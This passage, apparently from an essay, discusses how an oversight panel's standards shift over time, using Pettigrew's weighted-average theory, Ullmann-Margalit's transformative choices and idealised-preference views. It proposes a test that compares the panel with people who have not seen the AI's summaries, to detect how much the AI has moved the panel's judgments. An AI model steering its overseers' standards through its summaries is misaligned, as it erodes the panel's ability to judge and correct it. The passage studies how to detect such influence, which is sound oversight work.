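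Pettigrew's broader theory of decisions takes a weighted average of each self's views. Suppose the panel's old standards rate a project at −10, its new ones rate it at +2, and rejecting it counts as 0. Rejection is better if the old standards get more than a sixth of the total weight. The method allows compromise, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the panel might choose different ones after its standards have shifted.

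Other philosophers doubt that any such calculation can settle the question. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some decisions change the standards people use to judge them, so people have no rational basis for choosing. Another approach asks what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Many would accept this approach in principle, but Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody can put a person into that state and ask them.

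Overseers may only need to treat old standards as a reason to investigate, without giving them the final say. In the 5% model, the panel's standards have moved by 4.6 points after a year. The council could show the evidence the panel saw that year, without the AI's summaries, to people who haven't used the AI. If their standards also moved by about 4 points, the evidence would explain most of the panel's change. If they moved by only 1 point, the council should find out where the other 3.6 points came from before it lets the panel approve anything irreversible.
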